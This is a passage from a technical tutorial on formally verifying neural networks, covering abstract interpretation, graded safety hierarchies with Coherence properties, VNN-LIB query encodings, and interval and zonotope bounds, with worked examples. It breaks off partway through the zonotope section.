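# Verifying neural networks against graded safety specifications: abstract interpretation, reachable sets and their limits

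## What it means to verify a neural network

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically how the trained network behaves on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. The methods come from program verification, which Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces back to a 1949 paper where Alan Turing proved a small factorial routine correct. Turing could check the routine against a mathematical definition of the factorial, but nobody has such a definition for recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, which is why engineers train networks for those tasks. Analysts therefore try to prove particular properties that a network ought to have, rather than full correctness. For instance, they may try to prove that its answer stays the same when an image is brightened slightly.

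Verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, usually treat a property as something that either holds or fails. In a more recent proposal, the analyst ranks the wrong outputs by how bad they are, and the verifier tries to prove a limit on how bad the network's output can be. The same methods work for both graded and yes-or-no properties.

### Networks and properties

A network is a function f: ℝᵐ → ℝⁿ. It takes m numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or sensor readings, and returns n scores, one for each class or action it can choose. In a feedforward network, the numbers pass through a series of layers without loops. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the previous layer's values by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant together, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. Verification work mostly assumes that this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z,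 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Urban (2020), in *Static Analysis of Neural Networks*, writes such a network as an ordinary program, a list of assignments with an "if negative, set to zero" after each hidden neuron, so methods for analysing programs can be applied to it.

After the last layer the network chooses the class with the largest score. (The convention varies. One much-studied aircraft controller takes the action with the lowest score.)

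Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, write a property as a precondition, which specifies the inputs that matter, and a postcondition, which specifies the acceptable outputs for those inputs. Let X be the set of those inputs, called the input region, and S the set of acceptable outputs. A network f satisfies the property if f(x) lies in S for every x in X.

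Suppose c is an image of a handwritten 7, with 784 pixels whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1. The input region could be every image whose pixels are each within ε = 0.1 of the corresponding pixel of c. This region is a box of radius ε around c, with separate lower and upper limits for each pixel. The acceptable outputs are all the score vectors in which the score for 7 is the largest.

An input region can cover a whole class of situations rather than surround a single example. One property of the aircraft controller requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever an intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the controller's own aircraft. Singh and colleagues call this kind of property global, and a property of the neighbourhood of one input local. Global properties give stronger guarantees, but they are hard to write for images because a single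 pixel has no meaning by itself. Much of the work on image classifiers therefore proves local properties, one test image at a time.

### Why a larger set can prove something

Testing means running the network on some of the inputs in X. One failed test shows that the property is false, but a million passed tests don't prove it true, because the region around the handwritten 7 contains infinitely many images. If pixels are stored at 256 brightness levels, the number of images is finite, but there are still too many to test them all. Each pixel has at least 26 levels within 0.1 of its original value, so the region contains more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images.

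A proof has to deal with all of them at once. The object of interest is the reachable set, f(X), meaning all the outputs that the network can produce from the input region. The property holds exactly when f(X) lies inside S. Unfortunately the reachable set of a realistic network has a very complicated shape, since every ReLU can put a bend in it, and computing it exactly soon becomes too expensive. Verifiers instead compute a simpler set R that contains all of f(X) and possibly some outputs that the network never produces. Such a set is an over-approximation. If R fits inside S, then f(X), which lies inside R, must fit inside S as well. A set that was too small would be useless for this purpose, because the one bad output might be among those left out. (The outputs of a test run form exactly such a set.)

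With a single output, the sets are segments of a number line. Albarghouthi gives a deliberately trivial network that computes x + (−x). Its output is always 0, so the reachable set is one point. If x ranges over [0, 1], a verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity puts −x in [−1, 0], adds the two ranges, and gets [−1, 1] as its enclosure of the output.

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 2. Every value in the enclosure [−1, 1] is below 2, so the true output is too. This proof is valid even though the enclosure is very crude.

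Change the limit to 0.5 and the segment sticks out past it. The property is still true, since the output is still 0. But compare a second network that computes x − y, where x and y each range over [0, 1] independently. The same calculation gives the same segment [−1, 1], and this network really does reach 1. So one enclosure is compatible with a network that satisfies the property and with a network that violates it, and nothing follows from the fact that it spills over. (Only if an enclosure lay entirely outside the acceptable set would it count against the network, since then every input would be a failure.)

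### Proven, refuted, undecided

A verifier proves the property if its enclosure fits inside the acceptable set, and refutes it if it finds a concrete input in the region whose output is unacceptable. Anyone can check such a counterexample by running the network once. For example, if the network computes x − y and the limit is 0.5, the input x = 1, y = 0 is a counterexample. If the verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the property is undecided.

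The last two are easy to confuse. Urban's scheme, for instance, reports "stable" when the enclosure fits and "alarm" otherwise, and an alarm may or may not correspond to a real failure. An alarm over x + (−x) would be false. It seems best to treat any alarm as "undecided" until someone finds an input that causes a failure.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) treats completeness as the absence of false alarms, which is roughly the same if every undecided result counts as an alarm.

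Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answered "undecided" would be sound, and one that always answered "proven" would never leave a question open. For safety, unsoundness is the worse defect because it can give a dangerous network a false guarantee, whereas incompleteness means extra work or a missed guarantee for the user.

No tool can be complete for programs in general, because the problem is undecidable, as Patrick Cousot's overview page *Abstract Interpretation* points out. For ReLU networks, a complete verifier is possible in principle. These networks have no loops, and each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the network consists of finitely many linear pieces that a verifier can check one by one. The number of pieces can be enormous, so many practical verifiers give up completeness but keep soundness.

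Soundness in this sense is a claim about f as a function on real numbers. A deployed network runs on hardware that rounds its arithmetic, so *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network from its deployments. A proof about the theoretical network does not automatically hold for a deployed one.

### Abstract interpretation

The standard method for computing sound enclosures predates deep learning by decades. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) proposed it as a single framework for several kinds of computer program analysis that had looked unrelated. The method runs a computation on simple descriptions of sets instead of on single values, and the final set includes every possible result.

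People do this informally with signs. Someone who knows only that one number is negative and another is positive can say that their product is negative. They can say only that the sum might be negative, zero or positive, which is correct but imprecise.

To make this precise, call each description an abstract element, and write γ(a) for the concrete set that the element a stands for. The pair of endpoints [0, 1] is an abstract element, for example, and the concrete set behind it is the infinite set of numbers from 0 to 1. An abstract domain is a family of such descriptions, such as all intervals. Now take any step h of the computation, say one layer's weighted sums or one ReLU. The analysis replaces it with an abstract step h♯ that turns descriptions into descriptions, and the abstract step has to obey one rule:

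h(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(h♯(a)) for every abstract element a.

The new description must cover every result of applying the real step to what the old description covers, and it may cover more.

The rule is useful because it also holds for sequences of steps. Suppose a network applies h₁ and then h₂. By the rule for h₁, every actual value after the first step lies in γ(h₁♯(a)). By the rule for h₂, applying h₂ to any value in that set gives a result in γ(h₂♯(h₁♯(a))). The final description therefore covers everything the two steps can produce, and the same argument extends to any number of layers. A verifier's designer needs to check each type of step only once to establish soundness for the whole network.

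Chaining also accumulates slack. A small example of Urban's shows how much can build up in three layers. Relabelled, the network has inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1, and computes

- u = x + y + 4 and v = 0.5x + 0.5y + 3,
- p = 2u + 3v and q = u − v,
- the two output scores A = p − q − 14 and B = 0.5p − 1.5q − 8.

A ReLU follows each of u, v, p and q, but none of these values goes negative here, so the ReLUs change nothing. The property to verify is that the network always chooses A.

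| Quantity | Range from interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| u | [4, 6] | [4, 6] |
| v | [3, 4] | [3, 4] |
| p | [17, 24] | [17, 24] |
| q | [0, 3] | [1, 2] |
| A | [0, 10] | [2, 8] |
| B | [−4, 4] | [−1, 1] |

The computed ranges for A and B overlap between 0 and 4, so the analysis cannot rule out that B wins, and the property is undecided. The property is nevertheless true, since substituting back gives A − B = 2(x + y) + 3, which is always at least 3. The analysis first loses precision at q, because intervals do not capture that u and v rise together. It gets the lower limit of 0 by pairing u = 4 with v = 4, but u equals 4 only when both inputs are 0, and v equals 4 only when both are 1.

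The rule also allows descriptions other than intervals. Richer ones can keep track of such connections but require more computation, and Singh and colleagues regard this trade-off between computation and precision as the main consideration in designing a verifier. Feedforward networks are in one respect easier to analyze than the programs Cousot and Cousot had in mind, because they finish after a fixed number of steps. A loop in a program may repeat an unknown number of times, and part of the 1977 paper deals with approximating the result when the repetition has no finite end.

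### An overlap between two critical signs

In Urban's network, the overlap comes only from loose bounds, and more careful computation removes it. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025) ask in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* whether removing it is always necessary.

In one example, a mobile robot uses a network to read road signs from camera images. The analyst considers disturbances to a patch of one image and computes bounds on each score under those disturbances. The score for "stop" lies in [1, 3] and the score for "yield" in [2, 4]. These bounds allow "stop" to score 3 and "yield" 2, or "stop" 1 and "yield" 4. They therefore leave undecided both the claim that the robot always reads "stop" and the claim that it always reads "yield". An incomplete verifier would return "unknown", while a complete one would have to split the problem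 into smaller pieces and repeat the analysis on each.

But both signs warn of a place where carrying on at full speed could be dangerous. Marzari and colleagues group them as "Critical Safety Signs", unlike an ordinary sign such as a 50 mph limit. The "yield" score never drops below 2, so the network cannot output any sign whose score always stays below 2. If this rules out every ordinary sign, the answer set (the classes that the bounds cannot rule out) contains only "stop" and "yield". The verifier has then proven that the robot will read a critical sign, using the same bounds that could not settle the sharper question. Marzari and colleagues call a network abstract safe when such a proof succeeds for a tolerated group but not for the strictest requirement.

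The value of a proof about the group depends on what the robot does next. A robot that reads "yield" as "stop" halts unnecessarily, but one that reads "stop" as "yield" could enter a junction where it should have waited, and it is not obvious that anyone should tolerate that. Marzari and colleagues reply that the robot can have a fallback, which is to slow down and stop at any critical sign, even a "yield". Confusing the two signs then does little harm, and a proof about the group is about as good as a proof about the sign. Without the fallback, grouping them would hide the more dangerous mistake. Marzari and colleagues accept that the grouping reflects the analyst's judgement and knowledge of the setting, which no verifier can check.

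## Writing a specification with several safety levels

A verifier proves that a network's outputs stay inside a set, so an analyst who considers some errors worse than others has to express that ranking as sets. Marzari and colleagues do this with safety levels. Each level specifies the outputs that the analyst tolerates at a given degree, and coarser levels include more outputs. The levels form a safety hierarchy, which the analyst fixes before the verifier runs.

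### Nested levels

The simplest hierarchy is a chain in which every level contains the one before it. Marzari and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has five possible answers, c₁ to c₅. The analyst accepts c₂, c₃ and c₅, would put up with c₁, and wants to exclude c₄ altogether:

{c₂, c₃, c₅} ⊂ {c₁, c₂, c₃, c₅} ⊂ {c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅}

The last set contains every answer, so a proof that the network's answer lies in it proves nothing. It represents failure.

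The result for a given input region is the smallest level that contains the answer set. If the bounds leave only c₂ and c₅, the result is the first level and the network is safe in the ordinary sense, although the bounds don't determine which of the two it will output. If the bounds also leave c₁, the result is the second level and the network is abstract safe. If c₄ remains possible, only the last level contains the answer set.

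Levels are easier to interpret if they rank outputs by harm alone. Marzari and colleagues suggest that c₁ might be more tolerable than c₄ because it is unlikely to occur, but this seems a poor reason for choosing its level. The proof covers every input in the region, likely or not, and if c₁ is harmful, its rarity belongs in a separate estimate of risk.

### Overlapping categories

A chain works when the outputs have one natural order, which image classes often lack. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes: airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Marzari and colleagues define three hierarchies for it, each of which also includes the set of all ten classes and the empty set.

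| Hierarchy | Other levels |
|---|---|
| C₁ | each of the ten classes alone |
| C₂ | Terrain Vehicles (car, truck, horse), Other Vehicles (airplane, ship), Mammals (cat, deer, dog, horse), Non-mammals (bird, frog), {horse} |
| C₃ | Vehicles, Animals, {horse} |

C₁ allows no confusion between classes. C₂ allows a cat to be classified as a dog but not as a car, and C₃ separates only animals from vehicles. {horse} is unusual because no other class has a level to itself in C₂ or C₃. It has one because people ride horses, so "horse" belongs to both a group of vehicles and a group of animals.

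Because C₂ includes {horse}, the verifier has a smallest level to report when it proves that the network always answers "horse". Terrain Vehicles and Mammals also contain this answer, but neither group lies inside the other, so without {horse} there would be no smallest level.

The same problem arises whenever two levels overlap, which leads to two requirements on any hierarchy. The set of all outputs must be a level, so that every answer set fits somewhere. And the levels must be closed under intersection, meaning that whatever two levels have in common is itself a level. (This is also why C₂ needs the empty set, because Terrain Vehicles and Other Vehicles have nothing in common. The empty set does no harm, since a network always gives some answer.)

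### Rounding up to a level

Let O be the set of all the network's possible answers, and let ρ(A) be the smallest level that contains the answer set A. Finding ρ(A) resembles rounding a number up to the next integer, and it has the same three properties:

- It is extensive: A ⊆ ρ(A). Rounding up never loses an answer.
- It is monotone: if A ⊆ B, then ρ(A) ⊆ ρ(B). More possible answers never lead to a stricter level.
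- It is idempotent: ρ(ρ(A)) = ρ(A). Rounding a second time changes nothing.

A function with these properties is an upper closure operator. Marzari and colleagues define a hierarchy as such an operator and use one symbol for both the operator and its list of levels. They also pair each class with its score or range of scores, but their levels sort outputs by class alone.

Defining the operator is equivalent to listing the levels. Given an operator ρ, the levels are the sets that ρ leaves unchanged. O is a level because ρ(O) contains O by the extensive property, and no set of answers is larger than O. The intersection of two levels L and M is also a level. Since L ∩ M lies inside L, monotonicity gives ρ(L ∩ M) ⊆ ρ(L) = L, and similarly ρ(L ∩ M) ⊆ M. So ρ(L ∩ M) lies inside L ∩ M, and since it also contains L ∩ M by the extensive property, the two are equal.

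Conversely, if a finite list of levels includes O and is closed under intersection, then every answer set A has a smallest level containing it, which is the intersection of all the levels that contain A. There is at least one such level, because O contains A. The intersection is on the list, contains A, and lies inside every other level that contains A.

In C₂, the union of two levels is not always a level. For a photograph of a horse, the answer set {horse, truck} rounds up to Terrain Vehicles and {horse, cat} rounds up to Mammals, but {horse, cat, truck} rounds up to the set of all ten classes, which counts as failure. C₂ therefore allows either confusion alone, but verification fails when the verifier can't rule out either one. An analyst who wants to allow both has to add a level that contains both groups, along with any new intersections this creates. Because the groups overlap, C₂ also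 allows a truck to be read as a horse but not as a ship, which the analyst may not have intended.

### Levels for continuous outputs

Some networks output numbers that a machine acts on directly, instead of scores from which the largest is picked. Marzari and colleagues study a simulated robot that has to follow a humanoid figure without colliding with it. Its network outputs a linear velocity v, which is negative when the robot moves backward, and an angular velocity ω for turning. For each of three dangerous situations, they divide the possible velocities into classes, each a box with lower and upper limits on v and ω, and group the classes into levels.

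| Situation | Safe | Abstract safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The humanoid approaches, and the robot should back away | v ≤ −0.4 and 0 ≤ ω ≤ 0.1 | v ≤ −0.4, any ω |
| 2. The humanoid walks away, and the robot should follow | v ≥ 0.4 and 0 ≤ ω ≤ 0.1 | v ≥ 0, any ω |
| 3. The humanoid approaches from behind, and the robot should turn | v ≥ 0 and ω ≥ 0.1 | v ≥ −0.4, any ω |

In each row the safe box lies inside the abstract safe box, so the levels form a chain. Marzari and colleagues describe the relaxed level in situation 1 as tolerating a robot that backs away slowly while turning, but their limit on v is the same at both levels. Only the turning is relaxed, so a robot that backs away at 0.2 fails both. In situation 3 the relaxed level permits any ω, including no turn at all, and any v down to −0.4. A robot that reverses at 0.4 towards the humanoid behind it would count as abstract safe. That seems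 hard to justify, and the verifier cannot flag it because it only checks the network against the boxes it is given.

### Coherence and Abstract Coherence

The idea of a tolerated group of answers is slightly older than Abstract DNN-Verification. *Adversities in Abstract Interpretation* (Giacobazzi, Mastroeni and Perantoni, 2024) used an abstraction of the network's answers to model the classification error an analyst is willing to accept, which gave weaker forms of robustness. Marzari and colleagues build on one of these, called Coherence.

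Let P(x) be the set of perturbed versions of an input x, including x itself. For any set of inputs B, let N(B) be the set of answers that the network actually gives on B. The network satisfies Coherence on a set of inputs if, for every x in that set,

ρ(N(P(x))) ⊊ O.

In words, all the answers that the network gives near x fit inside some level smaller than the set of all answers.

N(P(x)) usually involves infinitely many inputs, so nobody can compute it by running the network. Abstract Coherence replaces it with something a verifier can compute. Take a box of inputs X and a box X⁺ that contains it, widened by whatever disturbance the analyst wants to allow. Run a sound analysis on X⁺, and let N♯(X⁺) be the resulting answer set. The network satisfies Abstract Coherence on X if

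ρ(N♯(X⁺)) ⊊ O.

A network that satisfies this condition is abstract safe. Marzari's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, states the definition with the strict sign ⊊, meaning "inside and not equal to". The strict sign is necessary because every set of answers lies inside O, so with ⊆ the condition would hold for every network on every input.

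Coherence depends only on the network, but Abstract Coherence also depends on the analysis used. The same network can fail Abstract Coherence under one analysis and pass under another that computes tighter bounds.

### Theorem 1 and its counterexample

Marzari and colleagues prove as their Theorem 1 that Abstract Coherence on X implies Coherence for every x in X, and that the converse fails. The first half follows from soundness and monotonicity. Suppose every perturbed input in P(x) lies in the widened box X⁺. Then N(P(x)) ⊆ N(X⁺), and N(X⁺) ⊆ N♯(X⁺) because the analysis is sound. Monotonicity carries the inclusion over to the levels:

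ρ(N(P(x))) ⊆ ρ(N♯(X⁺)) ⊊ O.

This is the half that matters in practice, since it allows a computed answer set to stand in for the true one.

For the second half they give a small network with two inputs between 0 and 1. Marzari includes its weights, so anyone can redo the calculation. The hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), and the output scores are

- y₁ = 0.8h₁ + 0.3h₂,
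- y₂ = −0.1h₁ − h₂,
- y₃ = 0.5h₁ + 0.6h₂.

The levels are {c₁}, {c₁, c₂} and the set of all three answers (plus the empty set), so c₃ is the answer to exclude.

To test Coherence, Marzari and colleagues perturb the point (0.5, 0.5) only to inputs whose two coordinates are equal. If both equal t > 0, then h₁ = 3t and h₂ = 0, and the scores are 2.4t, −0.3t and 1.5t. The network always answers c₁, so Coherence holds. To test Abstract Coherence, they run interval arithmetic on the whole square and get y₁ in [0, 3], y₂ in [−2.3, 0] and y₃ in [0, 2.7]. These bounds give the answer set {c₁, c₃}. The only set in the specification that contains both answers is the set of all answers, so Abstract Coherence fails.

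However, the first test covers a diagonal line and the second covers the whole square, and the network behaves differently on the two. Subtracting the scores gives y₃ − y₁ = 0.3(h₂ − h₁), so c₃ beats c₁ exactly when h₂ > h₁, or equivalently when x₁ > 5x₂. This region is a triangle that covers a tenth of the square. At (1, 0), for example, the scores are 1.4, −2.1 and 1.7. Marzari and colleagues report a violating input found with a verification tool, (0.2808, 0.0508), which lies within 0.5 of (0.5, 0.5) in each coordinate. If P(x) were the full box of radius 0.5, as in their general definition of the perturbation, Coherence would fail too.

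The computed answer set {c₁, c₃} contains exactly the answers that the network gives on the square, apart from a three-way tie at the origin, so the example does not distinguish computed answers from actual ones. Marzari and colleagues conclude that Coherence can miss unsafe behaviour because it covers only perturbations around a fixed point. In this example, it misses the behaviour because of the choice of a diagonal.

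The second half of the theorem is still true, and Urban's three-layer network shows it with a single region. That network always chooses A on the unit square, but interval arithmetic cannot rule out B. If the levels are {A} and {A, B}, the actual answers fit {A}, so Coherence holds with the whole square as the perturbation. The computed answer set is {A, B}, which contains every possible answer, so Abstract Coherence fails. The loose bounds cause this gap between the two properties, which is the gap the theorem is about.

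### A cat that is always a vehicle

A more practical weakness of both definitions is that neither refers to the correct answer. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a cat as a truck under every perturbation. Its answer set is {truck}, which rounds up to Vehicles in C₃. Vehicles is smaller than the set of all classes, so the network satisfies Abstract Coherence. It also passes under the stricter C₁, where {truck} is itself a level. As written, the condition tests a kind of consistency, namely whether the answers stay within one category. A network that gave the same wrong answer to every image would satisfy it.

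Marzari and colleagues clearly intend something stronger, since they say that classifying a cat as a car is unacceptable in C₂. The problem arises when the hierarchy contains several separate categories, as the CIFAR-10 hierarchies do. It doesn't arise in their five-answer example or in the robot's levels, because every non-empty level there contains the acceptable outputs.

The repair is to fix, for each input region, a level that contains the correct answer, and to require the answer set to lie inside it. For the photograph of a cat, this means Mammals in C₂ and Animals in C₃. The theory of closure operators survives the change. If k is the correct class, keep only the levels that contain k. The set of all classes is still among them, and the intersection of two sets that contain k also contains k, so the remaining levels again form a valid hierarchy. For the cat, the levels of all three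 hierarchies together reduce to a chain:

{cat} ⊂ Mammals ⊂ Animals ⊂ O

The answer set {truck} now fits only O, as it should. The levels still branch for a horse, because {horse} is a subset of both Mammals and Terrain Vehicles, so the analyst has to decide whether to accept only one of the branches or either.

### The query for a level

Once the level is fixed, an ordinary verifier can check it. Let L be the level, and let yᵢ be the score of class i. The network's choice lies outside L only if some class outside L has a score at least as large as every score in L. The verifier should therefore search the input region X for an input x that satisfies

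yⱼ ≥ yᵢ for every i in L, for at least one j outside L.

If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proven the level. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, except possibly when outputs tie. For example, the toy network with weights above scores zero on all three outputs at the origin, so the query would succeed there even if the network always broke ties in favour of c₁. Counting ties as failures is cautious, because it can only make a level harder to prove.

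With one class in L, this is the usual robustness property. {cat} has nine ways to fail, one for each other class, and each is a single comparison. Mammals has six ways to fail, and each requires one outside class to score at least as high as all four mammals. Animals has four ways to fail, each with six comparisons. A coarser level removes some ways to fail and adds conditions to the rest, so any counterexample to Animals is also a counterexample to Mammals and to {cat}.

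Most verifiers accept such queries in the VNN-LIB format. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes it as the de facto standard and as part of a fragment of SMT-LIB, an older language for automated provers. That fragment allows linear comparisons combined with "and" and "or", which are all that the query for a level contains.

It also matches the conventions of the field's annual competition, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). A specification there defines a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that no input satisfies the specification. The rules allow a specification to list alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold. Marzari and colleagues claim that analysts can easily encode their specifications in VNN-LIB for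 any existing tool, which is correct for a single level.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a new version of the format. In their syntax, after a line giving the version, the query for level {c₁, c₂} of the toy network looks like this:

```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [3]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
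(assert (and (>= Y[2] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[1])))
```

Numbering starts from zero, so Y[2] is the score of c₃. The first two assertions describe the square, and the third makes c₃ at least as large as both members of the level. The input (1, 0) satisfies all of them, which refutes the level. For Mammals, with the ten CIFAR-10 classes in their usual order, the output part becomes

```
(assert (or
  (and (>= Y[0] Y[3]) (>= Y[0] Y[4]) (>= Y[0] Y[5]) (>= Y[0] Y[7]))
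  (and (>= Y[1] Y[3]) (>= Y[1] Y[4]) (>= Y[1] Y[5]) (>= Y[1] Y[7]))
  (and (>= Y[2] Y[3]) (>= Y[2] Y[4]) (>= Y[2] Y[5]) (>= Y[2] Y[7]))
  (and (>= Y[6] Y[3]) (>= Y[6] Y[4]) (>= Y[6] Y[5]) (>= Y[6] Y[7]))
  (and (>= Y[8] Y[3]) (>= Y[8] Y[4]) (>= Y[8] Y[5]) (>= Y[8] Y[7]))
  (and (>= Y[9] Y[3]) (>= Y[9] Y[4]) (>= Y[9] Y[5]) (>= Y[9] Y[7]))))
```

The robot's velocities are simpler because no scores compete. If Y[0] is v and Y[1] is ω, the safe level in situation 1 fails when

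```
(or (> Y[0] -0.4) (< Y[1] 0.0) (> Y[1] 0.1))
```

and the abstract safe level fails when `(> Y[0] -0.4)`. Relaxing the level simply deletes two of the three ways to fail.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

The new version adds no expressive power for a graded specification on one network. Roy and colleagues keep the logical connectives, comparisons and arithmetic of version 1.0, and they define a query as true if some input satisfies all its assertions and false otherwise. The format has no construct for an ordered list of levels, so the analyst has to write one query for each level to be tested and use a separate program to keep track of their order.

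The improvements in version 2.0 are in precision. Version 1.0 had no formal syntax, and Roy and colleagues report that solvers implemented incompatible variants of it. It also had no defined semantics, so no one could prove that a program translates levels into queries correctly. Version 2.0 has a grammar, typing rules and a formal semantics, and its designers have checked the whole standard for internal consistency in Agda, a proof assistant. The network stays in a separate file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained networks. Because ONNX has no formal semantics, the standard lists what a network format must supply and defines the meaning of queries relative to that.

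The word `real` in the declarations above is one of the new types. An analyst who writes it permits the solver to treat the network as a function on real numbers, and accepts that the result may not hold for the deployed network, which uses rounded arithmetic. Version 1.0 left this assumption unstated. An analyst who writes `float32` instead asks for a proof about 32-bit arithmetic, which many existing solvers cannot soundly provide.

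Version 2.0 also allows a query about several networks, or several copies of one, which could be useful for levels that have no label. With two copies of a classifier, an analyst could ask whether there are two inputs within ε of each other for which the first copy predicts a mammal and the second does not. Version 1.0 required merging the copies into one model first.

VNN-LIB 2.0 should not be difficult to adopt. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* offers parsers for C++, Python, Julia and Agda, and lists three changes for solver developers: adding the library, updating the code that reads the property, and supporting a new command line format.

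### Who decides what counts as worse

Marzari and colleagues accept that the levels are subjective, but argue that verification already depends on judgements of this kind. Their argument has some merit, because someone also has to choose the radius ε for an image, or the threshold of 1,500 in the aircraft controller's property, and neither number can be derived from a theorem.

But a hierarchy gives the analyst more room to make mistakes or cheat. With ten classes, an analyst who has already seen the answer set can declare it a level and report the network as abstract safe, as long as the set leaves out at least one class. The analyst can prevent this by fixing the hierarchy before verification and publishing it with the result. Without the list of levels, a reader learns almost nothing from the phrase "abstract safe". A published list can still contain a bad level, as the robot's third situation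 shows, but a reader can see it and object.

A shared category also ignores the direction of an error. Reading "stop" as "yield" is more dangerous than the reverse, but both errors fall within the same set, {stop, yield}. The fallback of stopping at every critical sign removes the danger, but it also makes the distinction between the signs useless to the robot.

It is better to give each input region its own levels. Around a photograph of a "yield" sign, the levels can be {yield}, {yield, stop} and the set of all labels. Around a photograph of a "stop" sign, they can be just {stop} and the set of all labels. Mistaking a yield sign for a stop sign is then tolerable, but the reverse is not. Nothing changes for the solver, which receives one region and one level at a time. The robot experiment already sets levels this way, with separate thresholds for each situation.

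Analysts can define the levels systematically by writing a table of costs, where cost(k, j) is the harm done when the correct answer is k and the network answers j. For a region whose correct answer is k, the level of degree t contains all the answers j with cost(k, j) ≤ t. If cost(k, k) = 0, every level contains k, and the levels form a chain because raising t can only add answers. A common scale also makes results comparable, since a proof at degree 2 then sets the same limit on harm for every image. Research on cost-sensitive robustness starts from tables of this kind. The table is as subjective as any other hierarchy, but it lists each judgement separately, so others can dispute individual entries.

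This solution requires knowing the correct answer throughout the region. That is reasonable for small changes to a labelled photograph, where verification usually assumes that the label stays the same. For a global property, a single region may contain some inputs for which the correct answer is "stop" and others for which it is "yield". The analyst then has to split the region by correct answer, or use a level strict enough for the most dangerous input in it.

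## Computing the set of possible outputs

How tightly a verifier can enclose the reachable set depends on its abstract domain. One network is small enough to compare the main domains by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and it computes

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),
- y₁ = h₁ + 1, y₂ = h₁ − h₂, y₃ = 2h₂ + 0.5 and y₄ = −h₁.

The network chooses the class with the largest of the four scores.

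The input to the first hidden neuron lies between 0 and 2, so the ReLU never changes it, and h₁ = x₁ + x₂ everywhere in the region. The input to the second lies between −1 and 1. A neuron like this, whose input can be negative or positive within the region, is called unstable. Without unstable neurons, the network would be a single linear function on the region, and finding the exact range of any score would be easy.

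### Intervals

Interval arithmetic gives h₁ in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1], and from these

y₁ in [1, 3], y₂ in [−1, 2], y₃ in [0.5, 2.5], y₄ in [−2, 0].

Class 4 cannot win, because y₄ is at most 0 and y₁ is at least 1. But the ranges of y₁ and y₂ overlap, so class 2 stays in the answer set. It doesn't belong there, since

y₁ − y₂ = (h₁ + 1) − (h₁ − h₂) = 1 + h₂,

which is never below 1. As in the three-layer example from the introduction, intervals lose a connection: both scores contain h₁, but the analysis sets it to 0 to get y₁ = 1 and to 2 to get y₂ = 2.

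The verifier can fix this case by subtracting the formulas before inserting any numbers, because it needs only the sign of y₁ − y₂. The range of h₂ then puts y₁ − y₂ in [1, 2]. Subtracting first doesn't recover relations from earlier layers. For classes 1 and 3, the difference is y₁ − y₃ = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5, and interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 2.5], while the true range is [−0.5, 2.5]. The lower bound of −1.5 combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1, but h₂ equals 1 only at the input (1, 0), where h₁ is also 1.

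Intervals work better on small regions. Goubault and Putot, in *Abstraction-based verification of neural networks*, use the same two hidden neurons with outputs h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, and inputs near (1, 0). If each input can move by 0.1, intervals give [1.6, 2.4] and [−0.4, 0.4], which proves that the first output is larger. If each can move by 0.3, the ranges become [0.8, 3.2] and [−1.2, 1.2], which overlap, so the proof fails. The first output is still larger, because both hidden neurons stay positive and the outputs are therefore 2x₁, which is at least 1.4, and 2x₂, which is at most 0.6.

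Interval bounds become less precise in larger networks. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* analyses a toy network for runway overrun warnings, with six inputs and four hidden layers of three neurons each. The property requires one output score to exceed the other. Interval analysis places the difference between −6,171 and 5,000, a range that includes both positive and negative values and so neither proves nor disproves the property.

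### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep track of where the uncertainty in each quantity comes from. The analysis introduces noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1 (and have nothing to do with the radius ε), and writes every quantity as a constant plus multiples of them:

z = α₀ + α₁ε₁ + … + αₚεₚ.

The value of z ranges from α₀ minus the sum of the |αᵢ| to α₀ plus that sum. Two quantities can share a symbol, so they can rise and fall together. The set of joint values they can take is a zonotope, a convex shape with flat sides that is symmetric about its centre.

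In the worked network, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5ε₂. Weighted sums of such expressions are exact, so

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂,
x₁ − x₂ = 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂.

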